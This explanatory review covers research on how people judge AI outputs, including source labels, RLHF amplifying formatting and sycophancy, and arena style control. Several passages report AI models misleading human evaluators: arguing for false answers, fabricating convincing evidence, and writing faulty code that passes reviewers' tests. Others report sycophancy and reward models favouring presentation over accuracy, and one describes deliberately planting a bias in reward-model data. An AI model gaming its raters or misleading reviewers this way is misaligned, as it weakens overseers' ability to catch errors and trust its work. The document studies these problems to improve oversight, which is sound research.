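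Part of the third experiment shows what conversation adds, because some participants saw only a message stating which answer was correct. Among people without feedback who disagreed with the adviser in the first four rounds, 25% adopted the message's answer when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. With conversation, those figures rose to 81% and 48%. Talking to the AI seems to have made people much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but also much more willing to accept either, so they adopted more wrong answers than people who couldn't ask questions. The comparison is imperfect because different groups heard the right and wrong answers.

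Questioning can help in another way, because an AI model arguing for a false answer sometimes concedes. Across the four experiments, the AI conceded in 8% of the conversations where it was defending a falsehood, and in one of 1,467 where it was defending the truth. When it conceded, people almost never adopted its original answer. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 for the first three experiments. In the fourth they used the newer GPT-5, which did not concede once in 702 conversations, but they had also dropped the questions most likely to make a model concede.

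## Does the name attached to an output change how it is judged?

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people were more lenient towards an AI adviser than a human one, but the AI also wrote longer and more mathematical messages. To isolate the effect of a name, researchers have to keep the output the same and change only the source label, the statement or logo that identifies who or what produced it. Several teams have done this with charts and text. The label usually matters, often by a small amount, and the result depends on which labels they compared. Most of the evidence is about whether people trust a human author more than an AI. That is a separate question from whether they trust one AI company more than another, or a model advertised as powerful more than one advertised as basic.

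### Logos on charts

In a 2014 experiment, 517 students at a large university in the American Midwest looked at charts projecting the cost or waste from three nuclear fuel cycles. The researchers varied the chart's format (an ordinary area chart or one made of bubbles), whether it was static or interactive, and whether it carried the logo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or the US Department of Energy. The students rated the data's credibility by indicating on a five-point scale how much they agreed with statements such as "the data are accurate".

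The format made no significant difference. Interactive charts unexpectedly seemed slightly less credible than static ones, but that result only just reached significance (p = 0.046). The logo had a clearer effect. Students rated the same data about an eighth of a point more credible when it came with MIT's logo.

Some of that gap may reflect what students thought of the source, not the data. One of the statements was "the data are produced by a reputable source", and a shift of just under one point on that statement alone would account for the whole difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how reputable students considered MIT than of how accurate they considered its figures. Every chart also had one of the two logos, so we can't tell whether MIT's logo raised credibility or the department's lowered it.

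Only about a quarter of the students correctly identified the source afterwards. Either the logo influenced people who couldn't recall it, or it had a much larger effect on the minority who noticed it.

The logo's effect also depended on whom students already trusted. Before seeing the charts, 55% said they trusted university scientists more than federal agencies to tell the truth about nuclear fuel. These students found the data more credible under MIT's logo. The rest, who trusted both equally or preferred the agencies, gave similar ratings under either logo. The logo seems to have reminded students of an opinion they already held.

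### When a look acts as a source label

A chart can suggest who made it even without a logo. In *Quantifying Visualization Vibes* (2025), Fox, Morgenstern and colleagues replaced all the words in real charts with placeholders, then asked 78 Tumblr users and 240 US adults recruited online about the maker of each chart. Each person looked at five charts while imagining that they were scrolling through a social media feed. Many had definite ideas about the makers, including one who was 95% confident that a simple chart with two lines came from a news outlet because it looked like something from *The New York Times*. A recognisable house style may partly explain why news charts got higher trust ratings in Pandey and colleagues' survey.

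In a study by Fox and colleagues, how beautiful people found a chart explained 12% of the variation in how much they trusted its maker. This rose to 51% when the analysis also included how skilled the maker seemed at data analysis, whether the maker seemed to want to inform or persuade, and whether the maker seemed to share the viewer's values. Beauty mattered less when the maker seemed to want to inform. Lin and Thornton had traced the appeal of beautiful graphs to their makers' apparent competence, and these results suggest that apparent motives matter too.

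The 51% probably overstates what we learn from the extra questions. The same people gave all the ratings for a chart in one sitting, and thinking that someone wants to inform you is already close to trusting them.

Still, assumptions about motives could explain why good design sometimes reduces trust. MIT's *Charts can be social artifacts that communicate more than just data*, an article about this research, reports that people distrusted some charts because the neat arrangement made them seem like advertisements. Another viewer dismissed a hand-drawn chart by a Pulitzer-winning designer as the work of an attention-seeking Instagram influencer. In the team's earlier interviews, some people trusted relatively ugly charts because they assumed scientists had made them. These are individual reactions, so they can't show how often polish reduces trust.

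In a third survey, 40 people saw charts first without their text and then with it. Many assumed that a colourful grid came from an educational or scientific source, until they read the text and learned that it was about spices and came from a recipe website. They then tended to think an individual, probably a woman, had made it. They trusted it more than before, but thought its maker was less skilled with data.

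In a test of polish, removing the logos from a plain chart and a polished one doesn't guarantee that people will think both came from the same source. If the polished chart looks like marketing, some of the difference in trust will come from what people think of marketers.

### Human and AI labels on the same text

Researchers usually test this with text by telling some readers that a person wrote it and others that an AI did. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, asked 40 people without a medical background to rate their trust in answers to health questions. Health professionals had written some of the answers and GPT-4o the others. The researchers labelled each answer "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated", regardless of who had written it, and nobody saw the same answer under both labels.

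In Sun and colleagues' study, answers averaged 3.80 out of 5 with the human label and 3.67 with the AI label. The real author made a larger difference, with GPT-4o's answers averaging 3.85 and the professionals' 3.62, although the paper describes this effect as the smaller of the two. GPT-4o's answers also scored higher when both sets were labelled correctly, at 3.78 against 3.67.

Eye-tracking showed that people looked at the label more often when it was "human" and at the answer more often when the label was "AI". So an AI label may encourage closer reading, though the researchers didn't test whether closer reading helped people catch mistakes.

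Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic*, did include text that people should reject. They showed 505 US adults 32 comments on news articles, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation or a false choice. Each person saw either the same label on every comment or no labels. Participants rated the logical accuracy of each comment and, at the end, their trust in the commenter, both out of 5.

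| Label | Trust in the commenter | Logical accuracy of fallacious comments |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.06 | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.93 | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.83 | 2.40 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84, and that rating hardly changed with the label. So people rated sound comments about 1.4 points above fallacious ones when there was no label, but only about 0.5 points above when the comments were labeled as human-written. Because the human label raised ratings only for fallacious comments, it seems to have lowered people's sensitivity to the difference, not just made them more lenient, though this can't be confirmed because d' can't be calculated from average ratings.

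People in the two groups with human-led labels also finished sooner, in about 25 minutes instead of 28. They may have read less carefully because they saw less reason to be suspicious.

The wording of the mixed labels made a surprising difference. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean AI's ideas refined by a person. The first label accurately described every comment in the study, yet it left people as susceptible to fallacies as the false claim that a human had worked alone.

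The effect on fallacious comments was nearly a whole point, much larger than the 0.13 points in the health study. Seeing the same label 32 times in a row may have strengthened it, so a label on a single report might have a smaller effect.

### What the missing label adds

In Nahar and colleagues' study, the human label raised trust in the commenter by 0.86 points compared with no label. Trust was 0.76 points lower with an AI label than with a human one, but people who saw no label gave slightly lower ratings still. Without that unlabelled group, the results would have suggested that people penalise AI. The health study had no unlabelled group of human readers, so we can't say which of its two labels was responsible for the gap.

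Removing an AI label might help if the label makes people unfairly suspicious. It would do nothing if the problem is that a human label makes people careless. In that case, the concern is AI-produced work with a person's name on it.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a British experiment in which people judged an article less accurate when it was labeled as AI-generated than when it had no label. The experiment, run in mid-2024, used a random sample of 3,861 people designed to represent the adult population. Everyone read an article about universal basic income on a page that resembled the BBC News website. For half of them, the article ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and an AI icon.

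The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale. It also slightly reduced interest in the policy but did not significantly change support for it. The effect on accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. If the two halves of the sample carry equal weight, the reported figures imply a penalty of about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Wang and colleagues had expected the explanation to increase the penalty. They suggest that it made AI seem more normal. This fits the sample, in which about half the people had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure.

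An AI label lowered ratings in this experiment but not in the one on fallacies, perhaps because readers make different guesses about who wrote an unlabelled text. On a page that looks like the BBC's, they probably assume that a journalist wrote the article, so having no label works much like a human label. Readers have less reason to assume that a person wrote an anonymous comment under a news story, and by January 2026, when the fallacy study took place, they may also have suspected AI more readily. Neither team tested this explanation, but a researcher could do so by asking readers of unlabelled texts who they think the author is.

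Disclosing AI's role doesn't always reduce trust. In *LLM or Human*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people, mostly with experience of machine-learning research, to judge summaries of research papers. Humans wrote some of the summaries, AI wrote others from the full paper, and the rest were human summaries edited by AI. About half the participants were told which kind they were reading. The others had to guess, and did no better than chance. They correctly identified only three of the 33 fully AI-written summaries they judged.

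On a scale from −2 to 2, people who knew the source trusted human summaries more than people who had to guess it (0.78 compared with 0.38), and the same was true of AI-edited summaries (0.83 compared with 0.28). Ratings for summaries written entirely by AI barely differed, at 0.54 with disclosure and 0.51 without. Akpinar and colleagues say that disclosure helped these summaries too, but only the 0.54 was statistically different from zero, which isn't evidence that the two ratings differ. The study shows no sign of a penalty for AI among its readers, all of whom use AI themselves. The people who guessed are also an imperfect baseline, because being asked to look for AI involvement could make anyone more suspicious.

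### One AI company against another

The hospital manager might believe the 8% if it came from one company's system but question it if it came from another's. Researchers could test for this by showing people the same AI answer under different company names. Such experiments with human participants are hard to find, so there is little evidence on how much a company's brand changes people's judgement of an answer.

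The British experiment used ChatGPT's name but did not compare it with another system's name or a plain "AI-generated" label. The 0.163-point penalty may therefore partly reflect people's feelings about ChatGPT in particular, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

Surveys of users don't isolate the effect of the brand either. Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 users of AI chat services and found no significant difference in satisfaction between the three highest-rated, Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) surveyed DeepSeek and ChatGPT users in China on whether they agreed that DeepSeek is reliable and handles complex tasks well. Answers in both surveys depend on how the product has performed for the user as well as on its name. People also choose which services to use, so satisfaction may be hard to compare across services.

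The closest evidence from studies of people concerns countries rather than companies. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, report that how much an AI model persuades people does not depend on which country they think it comes from. This is some reason to doubt that a foreign name alone makes an argument fail. But persuasion is different from trust in a factual answer, and two companies from the same country can have very different reputations.

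The model name attached to a text can change how AI judges, which are models that grade text, rate it. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write ten blog posts and then judge all 30 with no names, the right names or the wrong names. Claude's name generally raised a post's score, and Gemini's lowered it. Claude picked its own posts as the best 46.7% of the time when judging without names, but only 18.5% of the time when they were labeled as Gemini's.

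AI judges' responses to labels are not a reliable guide to how people would respond, and they aren't consistent even from one task to another. In the health study, all eight AI judges gave higher trust ratings to answers labelled as human. Two of the same models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also took part in the fallacy study, where the AI judges' ratings stayed largely stable while people's changed a great deal. Results on national origin also differ. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a University of Zurich article, reports a strong bias against Chinese authorship among AI judges, whereas Liu and colleagues found that perceived origin made no difference to how well AI persuaded people. These findings don't directly contradict each other because the tasks were different, but using the AI judges to predict the human result would probably have given the wrong answer.

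### Advertised ability

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a company wrongly describes how good its model is. They assigned each of 162 people to one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each person first saw a landing page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw a page for the model they were about to use, a third saw one for a better model from the same family, and the rest saw one for a weaker model. Someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5.

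Everyone then used the model for three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to a potential employer and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Before starting, people who had seen a page that oversold the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 5.33 for those who had seen an accurate page and 4.79 for those who had seen one that undersold it. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use followed the same order (4.21, 4.05 and 3.96 out of 5).

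After using the models, the oversold group lowered their ratings and the undersold group raised theirs, but the oversold group's ratings were still higher. This remaining gap is more striking because the oversold group had weaker models on average. Their models were weaker because nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst.

The description also seemed to change how people worked, most clearly on the initials task. People with an oversold model sent more and shorter messages, with less time between them, and mostly gave orders. Those with an undersold model wrote longer messages, worked with it more collaboratively, and changed its wording more before submitting their phrases. Some of this may reflect the models themselves, since people with a weak model have more reason to keep asking for another try. The initials task also always came last, so the larger differences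 could have built up over the session.

Better real models led to significantly better finished work, while the landing page had no significant effect on quality. The estimated effect of the page was about a third as large as that of the model (0.14 standard deviations compared with 0.44), so a small benefit from overselling remains possible. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores agreed only modestly with human graders' scores, though about as well as the human graders agreed with one another.

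Morabito and colleagues conclude that people's ratings of a model still reflect how it was presented to them, even after they have used it. Their main evidence is that whether the model had met people's expectations and whether they had become more confident in working with it predicted how their opinion of it changed, but the quality of their work did not. This conclusion is a little too strong, because noisy quality scores make any link harder to detect, and saying that a model exceeded your expectations is close to saying that your opinion of it went up. A safer conclusion is that two people can rate equally good models differently because they expected different things.

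The experiment also doesn't show that advertising is harmless whenever the work comes out the same. As Morabito and colleagues point out, these participants were making something with the model, which could produce decent work whatever they thought of it. The experiment did not test reviewers who have to accept or reject a finished answer, for whom too much trust leads directly to an accepted error.

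### When a source label is fair evidence

None of this means that people should ignore where an output came from. If the hospital manager knows that one system's figures have been right 95% of the time and another's 80% of the time, she should trust the first system's more. Signal detection theory can say by how much. Under the model used earlier for d' and c, the threshold that keeps the expected cost of mistakes lowest is:

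c = (1 / d') × ln[(share of outputs that are wrong × cost of accepting a wrong one) / (share that are correct × cost of rejecting a correct one)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In an invented example, accepting a wrong figure costs the manager ten times as much as rejecting a correct one, and her sensitivity is 1.10. Her best threshold is then about −0.58 for the system that is right 95% of the time and about 0.83 for the other. She should therefore accept figures from the better system more readily, even when a figure from the other looks equally sound to her.

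The formula also shows that the better she can check a figure, the less weight she should give its source. If she checks against the hospital's records and her sensitivity rises to 3, the best thresholds move to about −0.21 and 0.31. If the records show conclusively whether the figure is right, she can ignore the source completely.

By this standard, the students who relied on MIT's logo were not unreasonable. They couldn't check projections of nuclear waste up to the year 2100, so their opinion of MIT was some of the best evidence they had. The people judging fallacies had less excuse, because everything they needed to assess the reasoning was on the page, and an argument doesn't become more logical because a person wrote it. A good track record can justify greater leniency, but not being worse at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

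A track record also has to concern the quality and the system being judged. The prestigious university's name on Correll and colleagues' bar-exam model was no evidence that the model treated candidates fairly. OpenAI's name covers both GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, and one model's record is weak evidence about the other. The labels "human" and "AI" are broader still. In the health study, readers couldn't tell from the "human" label whether the author was a doctor or someone who had never studied medicine.

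In most of these experiments, the researchers assigned labels without regard to quality, so the labels could not help anyone judge it. Outside the laboratory, a label or a familiar style may well be informative. Graham Jones, an anthropologist who worked on the research into charts and their makers, defends people who judge a chart by its apparent origin: "It is not erroneous for people to be drawing these inferences." He points out that drawing them takes considerable cultural knowledge. But that knowledge helps less when AI can copy a familiar style, as it did in Yang and colleagues' fake notices and receipts.

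## Does training on human ratings make models exploit presentation?

AI developers use people's judgements to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If they slightly prefer answers with bullet points, the model may end up using bullet points almost everywhere, whether or not its answers are right. Experiments support the idea that training amplifies formatting preferences in this way. It is less clear that RLHF makes people worse at spotting wrong answers, because the best-known experiment on this was flawed.

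### How a small preference becomes a habit

RLHF usually has three steps. People first see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which scores answers so that the scores predict people's choices. The usual formula for the chance that people choose answer A over answer B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the reward model's score, so equal scores mean a 50% chance. In the last step, developers train the AI model to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the training works perfectly, the chance of each answer becomes proportional to its earlier chance multiplied by e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

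Suppose people choose an answer with bullet points over the same answer in a plain paragraph 55% of the time. The formula turns that into a score gap of about 0.20. A model that used bullet points 30% of the time before training would use them 76% of the time afterwards if β is 0.1, and 96% of the time if β is 0.05. The model would use bullet points more often than raters chose them because training favours whatever scores higher instead of reproducing the raters' mix of choices.

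Training on human ratings can make a format more common even if raters don't care about the format itself. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training makes a trait more common if, roughly speaking, answers with that trait tend to score higher. If people prefer thorough answers, and thorough answers often contain lists, the model may learn to use more lists.

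Their formula also suggests why style can change more easily than accuracy. The size of the change depends partly on how often the model already shows the trait, so a trait it almost never shows will barely become more common unless the difference in score is very large. A model can add bullet points to almost any answer. But if it hasn't learned a fact, it will rarely produce the right answer, so training has little to reinforce.

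Shapira and colleagues tested sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), not formatting. Reward models scored agreement above correction on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Optimising for a reward model can therefore reduce an unwanted behaviour as well as increase it.

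### Which formats do raters and reward models favour?

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two chatbot answers. The table shows how often each format appeared in the answers people preferred and in those they rejected. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which GPT-4 and the reward model FsfairX compared 200 pairs of answers for each format. The answers in each pair differed only in whether they used the format, so 50% would mean no preference.

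| Format | Share of preferred answers | Share of rejected answers | GPT-4 chose the version with it | FsfairX chose the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| List | 38.8% | 31.7% | 75.8% | 68.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 80.5% | 28.5% |
| Link | 1.2% | 1.1% | 87.3% | 64.5% |
| Emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 86.8% | 15.0% |

The human votes are weaker evidence than the matched pairs because the preferred answers were also longer, averaging 192 words to 160, and may have come from better models that happened to use more formatting.

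The reward model FsfairX seems to have exaggerated small differences in its training data, which contained about 700,000 comparisons from mixed sources. Bold text appeared in 2.40% of the preferred answers and 1.74% of the rejected ones, and FsfairX scored the version with bold higher in nearly every pair. Emojis appeared in 0.49% of the preferred answers and 0.61% of the rejected ones, and FsfairX usually scored the version without them higher.

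To test for cause and effect, Zhang and colleagues planted a bias in a reward model's training data. They removed comparisons containing the format they wanted to study from a set of 71,600, then added pairs of answers that differed only in that format, always marking the formatted answer as better. Without the added pairs, the reward model chose lists 51% of the time and bold text 57.5% of the time. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or about 500 pairs at most, those figures rose to 77.5% and 88%. For lists, about 100 pairs were enough to reach 71.5%.

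A format preference was unusually easy to learn from these pairs, though, because the two answers differed only in format and the labels were always consistent. Real raters are less consistent, and real answers differ in many ways at once. The experiment shows how easily a reward model can pick up a preference for a format, but not how strong a preference it would learn from ordinary ratings.

Zhang and colleagues then used their reward models to train small Llama 3 models. Bold text and lists became more common, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither. The increase was larger when the model kept producing new answers for the reward model to score than when it learned from a fixed set of answers. The researchers did not test whether people could find errors in the resulting answers.

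A reward model that strongly favours a format may be reflecting what people like rather than exaggerating it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a popular training set. When only one of the two answers used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Reward models trained on the full set chose the list version in 89.5% of matched pairs, but people who judged the same pairs favoured lists about as often. The researchers suggest that a feature is more noticeable when little else differs, which could explain the higher rate in matched pairs.

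The reward models were much worse at predicting people's views on jargon and vagueness. They disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time and favoured both features more than people did. An AI model trained with them could become vaguer even though its raters dislike vagueness.

### Do people become worse at spotting errors?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people checked models' work before and after the models were trained on human ratings. The models, which were small and have long been superseded, answered questions about long passages and wrote programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program. Training hardly changed the models' accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong outputs that people accepted by 18 to 24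 percentage points.

In one of the reading tests, people misjudged 58.5% of the model's answers after it was trained, which is worse than chance. If about half of the answers were right, greater leniency can't fully explain this, because someone who accepted every answer would be wrong only about half the time. People probably also became less able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Much of the change was in content rather than presentation. The trained models made up more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. The programs also became harder to read, and so less polished.

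Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the software for the reading experiment cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never received the passages, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good.

When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

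This seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more accurate. But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups. They did not repeat the tests with people, so nobody knows whether people would have caught the errors in the 28% of questions their model still got wrong. They consider the underlying risk plausible. Human raters can also be in the reward model's position. For example, someone who rates an answer about readmissions without seeing the hospital's records can judge only whether 8% sounds right.

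### Can developers correct for this?

Deleting formatted answers from the training data works badly. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, they lost 57% of their training comparisons, and the reward model became about 4 to 8 percentage points less accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer. They had more success with a reward model that gives separate scores for quality and format. Training pushes the quality score to be unrelated to the amount of formatting. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5%, and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy on RewardBench.

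Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added examples in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. This cut the average gap between how often reward models and people favoured the features from 20.5 to 10 percentage points, and left RewardBench scores essentially unchanged. But for lists, the correction made the reward models disagree with people slightly more often, because people did like lists. Both teams measured the accuracy of the reward model, which is not the same as the accuracy of an AI model trained with it.

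Correcting one feature can shift the problem to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. As they increased the penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed this drop.

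One likely reason is that a length penalty discourages caveats. That is bad for oversight, since Steyvers and colleagues found that people believe confident answers more readily. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the correction caused the harm. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without creating another problem.

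*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes that reward models should not prefer a wrong answer just because it is wordier, a narrower goal than making them ignore length altogether.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach, which is to train models to give answers that are easier to check. The researchers first trained a model on school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and hard to follow. People with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. The reward did not use human ratings, so those ratings are not the only cause of answers that are hard to check.

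The researchers then trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They rewarded the larger model for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in an honest role and with wrong solutions in the other. Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions from the honest role. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct. Training for correctness alone produced correct solutions more often still, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

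This is stronger evidence than the reward-model corrections because it covers both the model's accuracy and people's ability to check its work. But the problems were simple and had known answers. The contest also taught the model to write wrong solutions that people found increasingly hard to spot, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains a separate model to rewrite finished solutions in a checkable form, to avoid the loss of accuracy. Accuracy did not fall, but the researchers have not yet tested the rewritten solutions with people.

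None of these experiments followed successive commercial models, so they can't show whether newer models use less formatting than older ones.

### Why an oversight result may not last

Suppose the hospital's reviewers catch 60 of every 100 errors in an AI system's reports, and the developer uses their ratings to train the next version. The reviewers give low ratings to reports in which they catch errors, but may give high ratings to reports whose errors they miss. Suppose training then removes half of the errors they can catch and none of the others. Reports that would have contained 100 errors now contain 70, and the reviewers catch 30 of those, or 43%.

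The reviewers are no worse at their job, and the system makes fewer mistakes. But anyone who still relies on the 60% figure will overestimate how well the reviewers protect the hospital. If training also makes the remaining errors more convincing, the reviewers will catch even fewer. Wen and colleagues reduced the first problem by comparing how often people accepted wrong outputs only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

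Further training could also make checking easier, as it did for the honest role in the maths contest. Developers can't tell which to expect from the reward model alone. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction to the same reward model can succeed or do harm depending on which AI model developers train with it. An oversight result therefore applies to the system version and reviewers tested, and a new version trained on those reviewers' ratings needs a new test.

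## Can statistics remove the effect of presentation from ratings?

A ranking site can correct for presentation when it turns people's votes into ratings. The usual method, style control, estimates how much length and formatting help an answer win, then removes that advantage from each model's rating. This can change rankings a great deal, but it is much less certain that the adjusted rankings are better, because a longer or better-organised answer may also be a better answer.

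### From votes to ratings

On an arena site, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the one they prefer. The best-known site is *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which began in 2023 within the research group LMSYS and is now run by the company Arena. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors learn the models' names only after voting, and votes cast after that don't count towards the rankings. Hiding the names prevents source labels from influencing the vote, but visitors still see each answer's length, layout and tone.

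The Bradley-Terry model turns these votes into ratings. It is the formula that reward models use, with a rating for each AI model in place of a score for each answer:

P(A wins) = σ(βA − βB)

Here β is a model's rating, not the training penalty from the previous section, and σ(x) means 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). An arena's software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together, so beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one. Sites usually scale the ratings so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 100-point lead then means odds of about 1.78 to 1, or 64% of the votes.

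### Adding style to the model

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added presentation to this formula:

P(A wins) = σ(βA − βB + Σ γf Δf)

Δf is the difference between the two answers in some feature f, and γf is the weight of that feature. The Σ adds up the contributions of all the features. The four features LMSYS used were length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The software estimates the weights and the ratings at the same time. If two answers match on every feature, the new term is zero, so an adjusted rating predicts how a model would do against answers as long and as heavily formatted as its own.

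LMSYS measured each difference relative to the total, as (A − B) / (A + B), so a gap of 20 tokens matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then put the features on a common scale, so that each weight refers to a difference of one standard deviation.

Raising e to the power of a weight gives the number that the odds are multiplied by. The weight for length was 0.249, and e^0.249 is about 1.28, so an answer one standard deviation longer had 28% higher odds of winning. For two evenly matched models, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%.

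The adjustment moved GPT-4o mini from sixth place to eleventh, Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to the features. An AI model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The table compares the paper's weights for length and formatting with the earlier ones.

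| Feature | Weight in 2024 | Weight in 2025 | Change in odds, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | +27% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | +2.9% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | +2.0% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | +1.4% |

Length has by far the largest weight in both years, partly because its weight includes some of the effect that would otherwise be attributed to formatting. When LMSYS left length out, the weights for lists and bold text were 0.111 and 0.056, about three or more times as large as with length included.

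Emojis made almost no difference, but people preferred enthusiastic answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them and are disappointed when it holds back. Adjusting for tone lowered Grok-3's rating and raised Claude 3.7's. But tone isn't purely presentation. An answer may sound dismissive because it refuses the request, and people may be voting against the refusal.

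Arena still uses style control, but not by default in every ranking. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search ranking has used the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default since August 2025, because style seemed to affect votes differently there. The past rankings that Arena released in April 2026 include versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents. The code is also public in *Arena-Rank*, a software package that the company released under its former name, LMArena.

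In May 2026, the company began to correct for two more biases it had found in votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. One favoured the answer on the left, and the other favoured models from the developer whose model had written the earlier replies. Correcting for position is easier to defend than correcting for length, because an answer's position has nothing to do with its quality if the site picks sides at random.

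### The French arena

Compar:IA is an arena run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) used its data to adjust for many more features than LMSYS had, including readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. They dropped ties and reconstructed the text each visitor could see when voting. Their formatting analysis covers 137,113 votes and 116 models. The full analysis covers the same models but only 127,092 votes, because some answers lacked a measurement.

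For each feature, the table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it had one standard deviation more of that feature than its rival.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
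| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

For evenly matched models, 19.0% higher odds raise the win rate from 50% to about 54%, and 11.0% higher odds raise it to about 53%. These figures aren't comparable with Chatbot Arena's, because Zilinskas and colleagues scaled the raw differences between answers instead of the relative differences.

Bold text had the strongest link with winning of any formatting feature, but the size of that link depends on what else is in the statistical model. Answers with many bold phrases also tend to be long and to have headers and lists, so the model has to divide the link with winning among these features. The 11.0% is therefore not the effect of adding bold text to an otherwise unchanged answer.

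Variety of vocabulary had a stronger link, with 16.8% higher odds, and was almost unrelated to length. It is doubtful whether this counts as presentation, because an answer that covers more ground or uses the proper technical terms will also have a more varied vocabulary. Adjusting for it could therefore remove the effect of content.

The link between bold text and votes was also much weaker in longer conversations. In the full analysis, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning a vote when people voted after one question, but only 3.1% higher odds after several. People may rely less on formatting once they have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. But visitors chose whether to continue, so the two groups could differ in other ways.

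The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-OSS-120B, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

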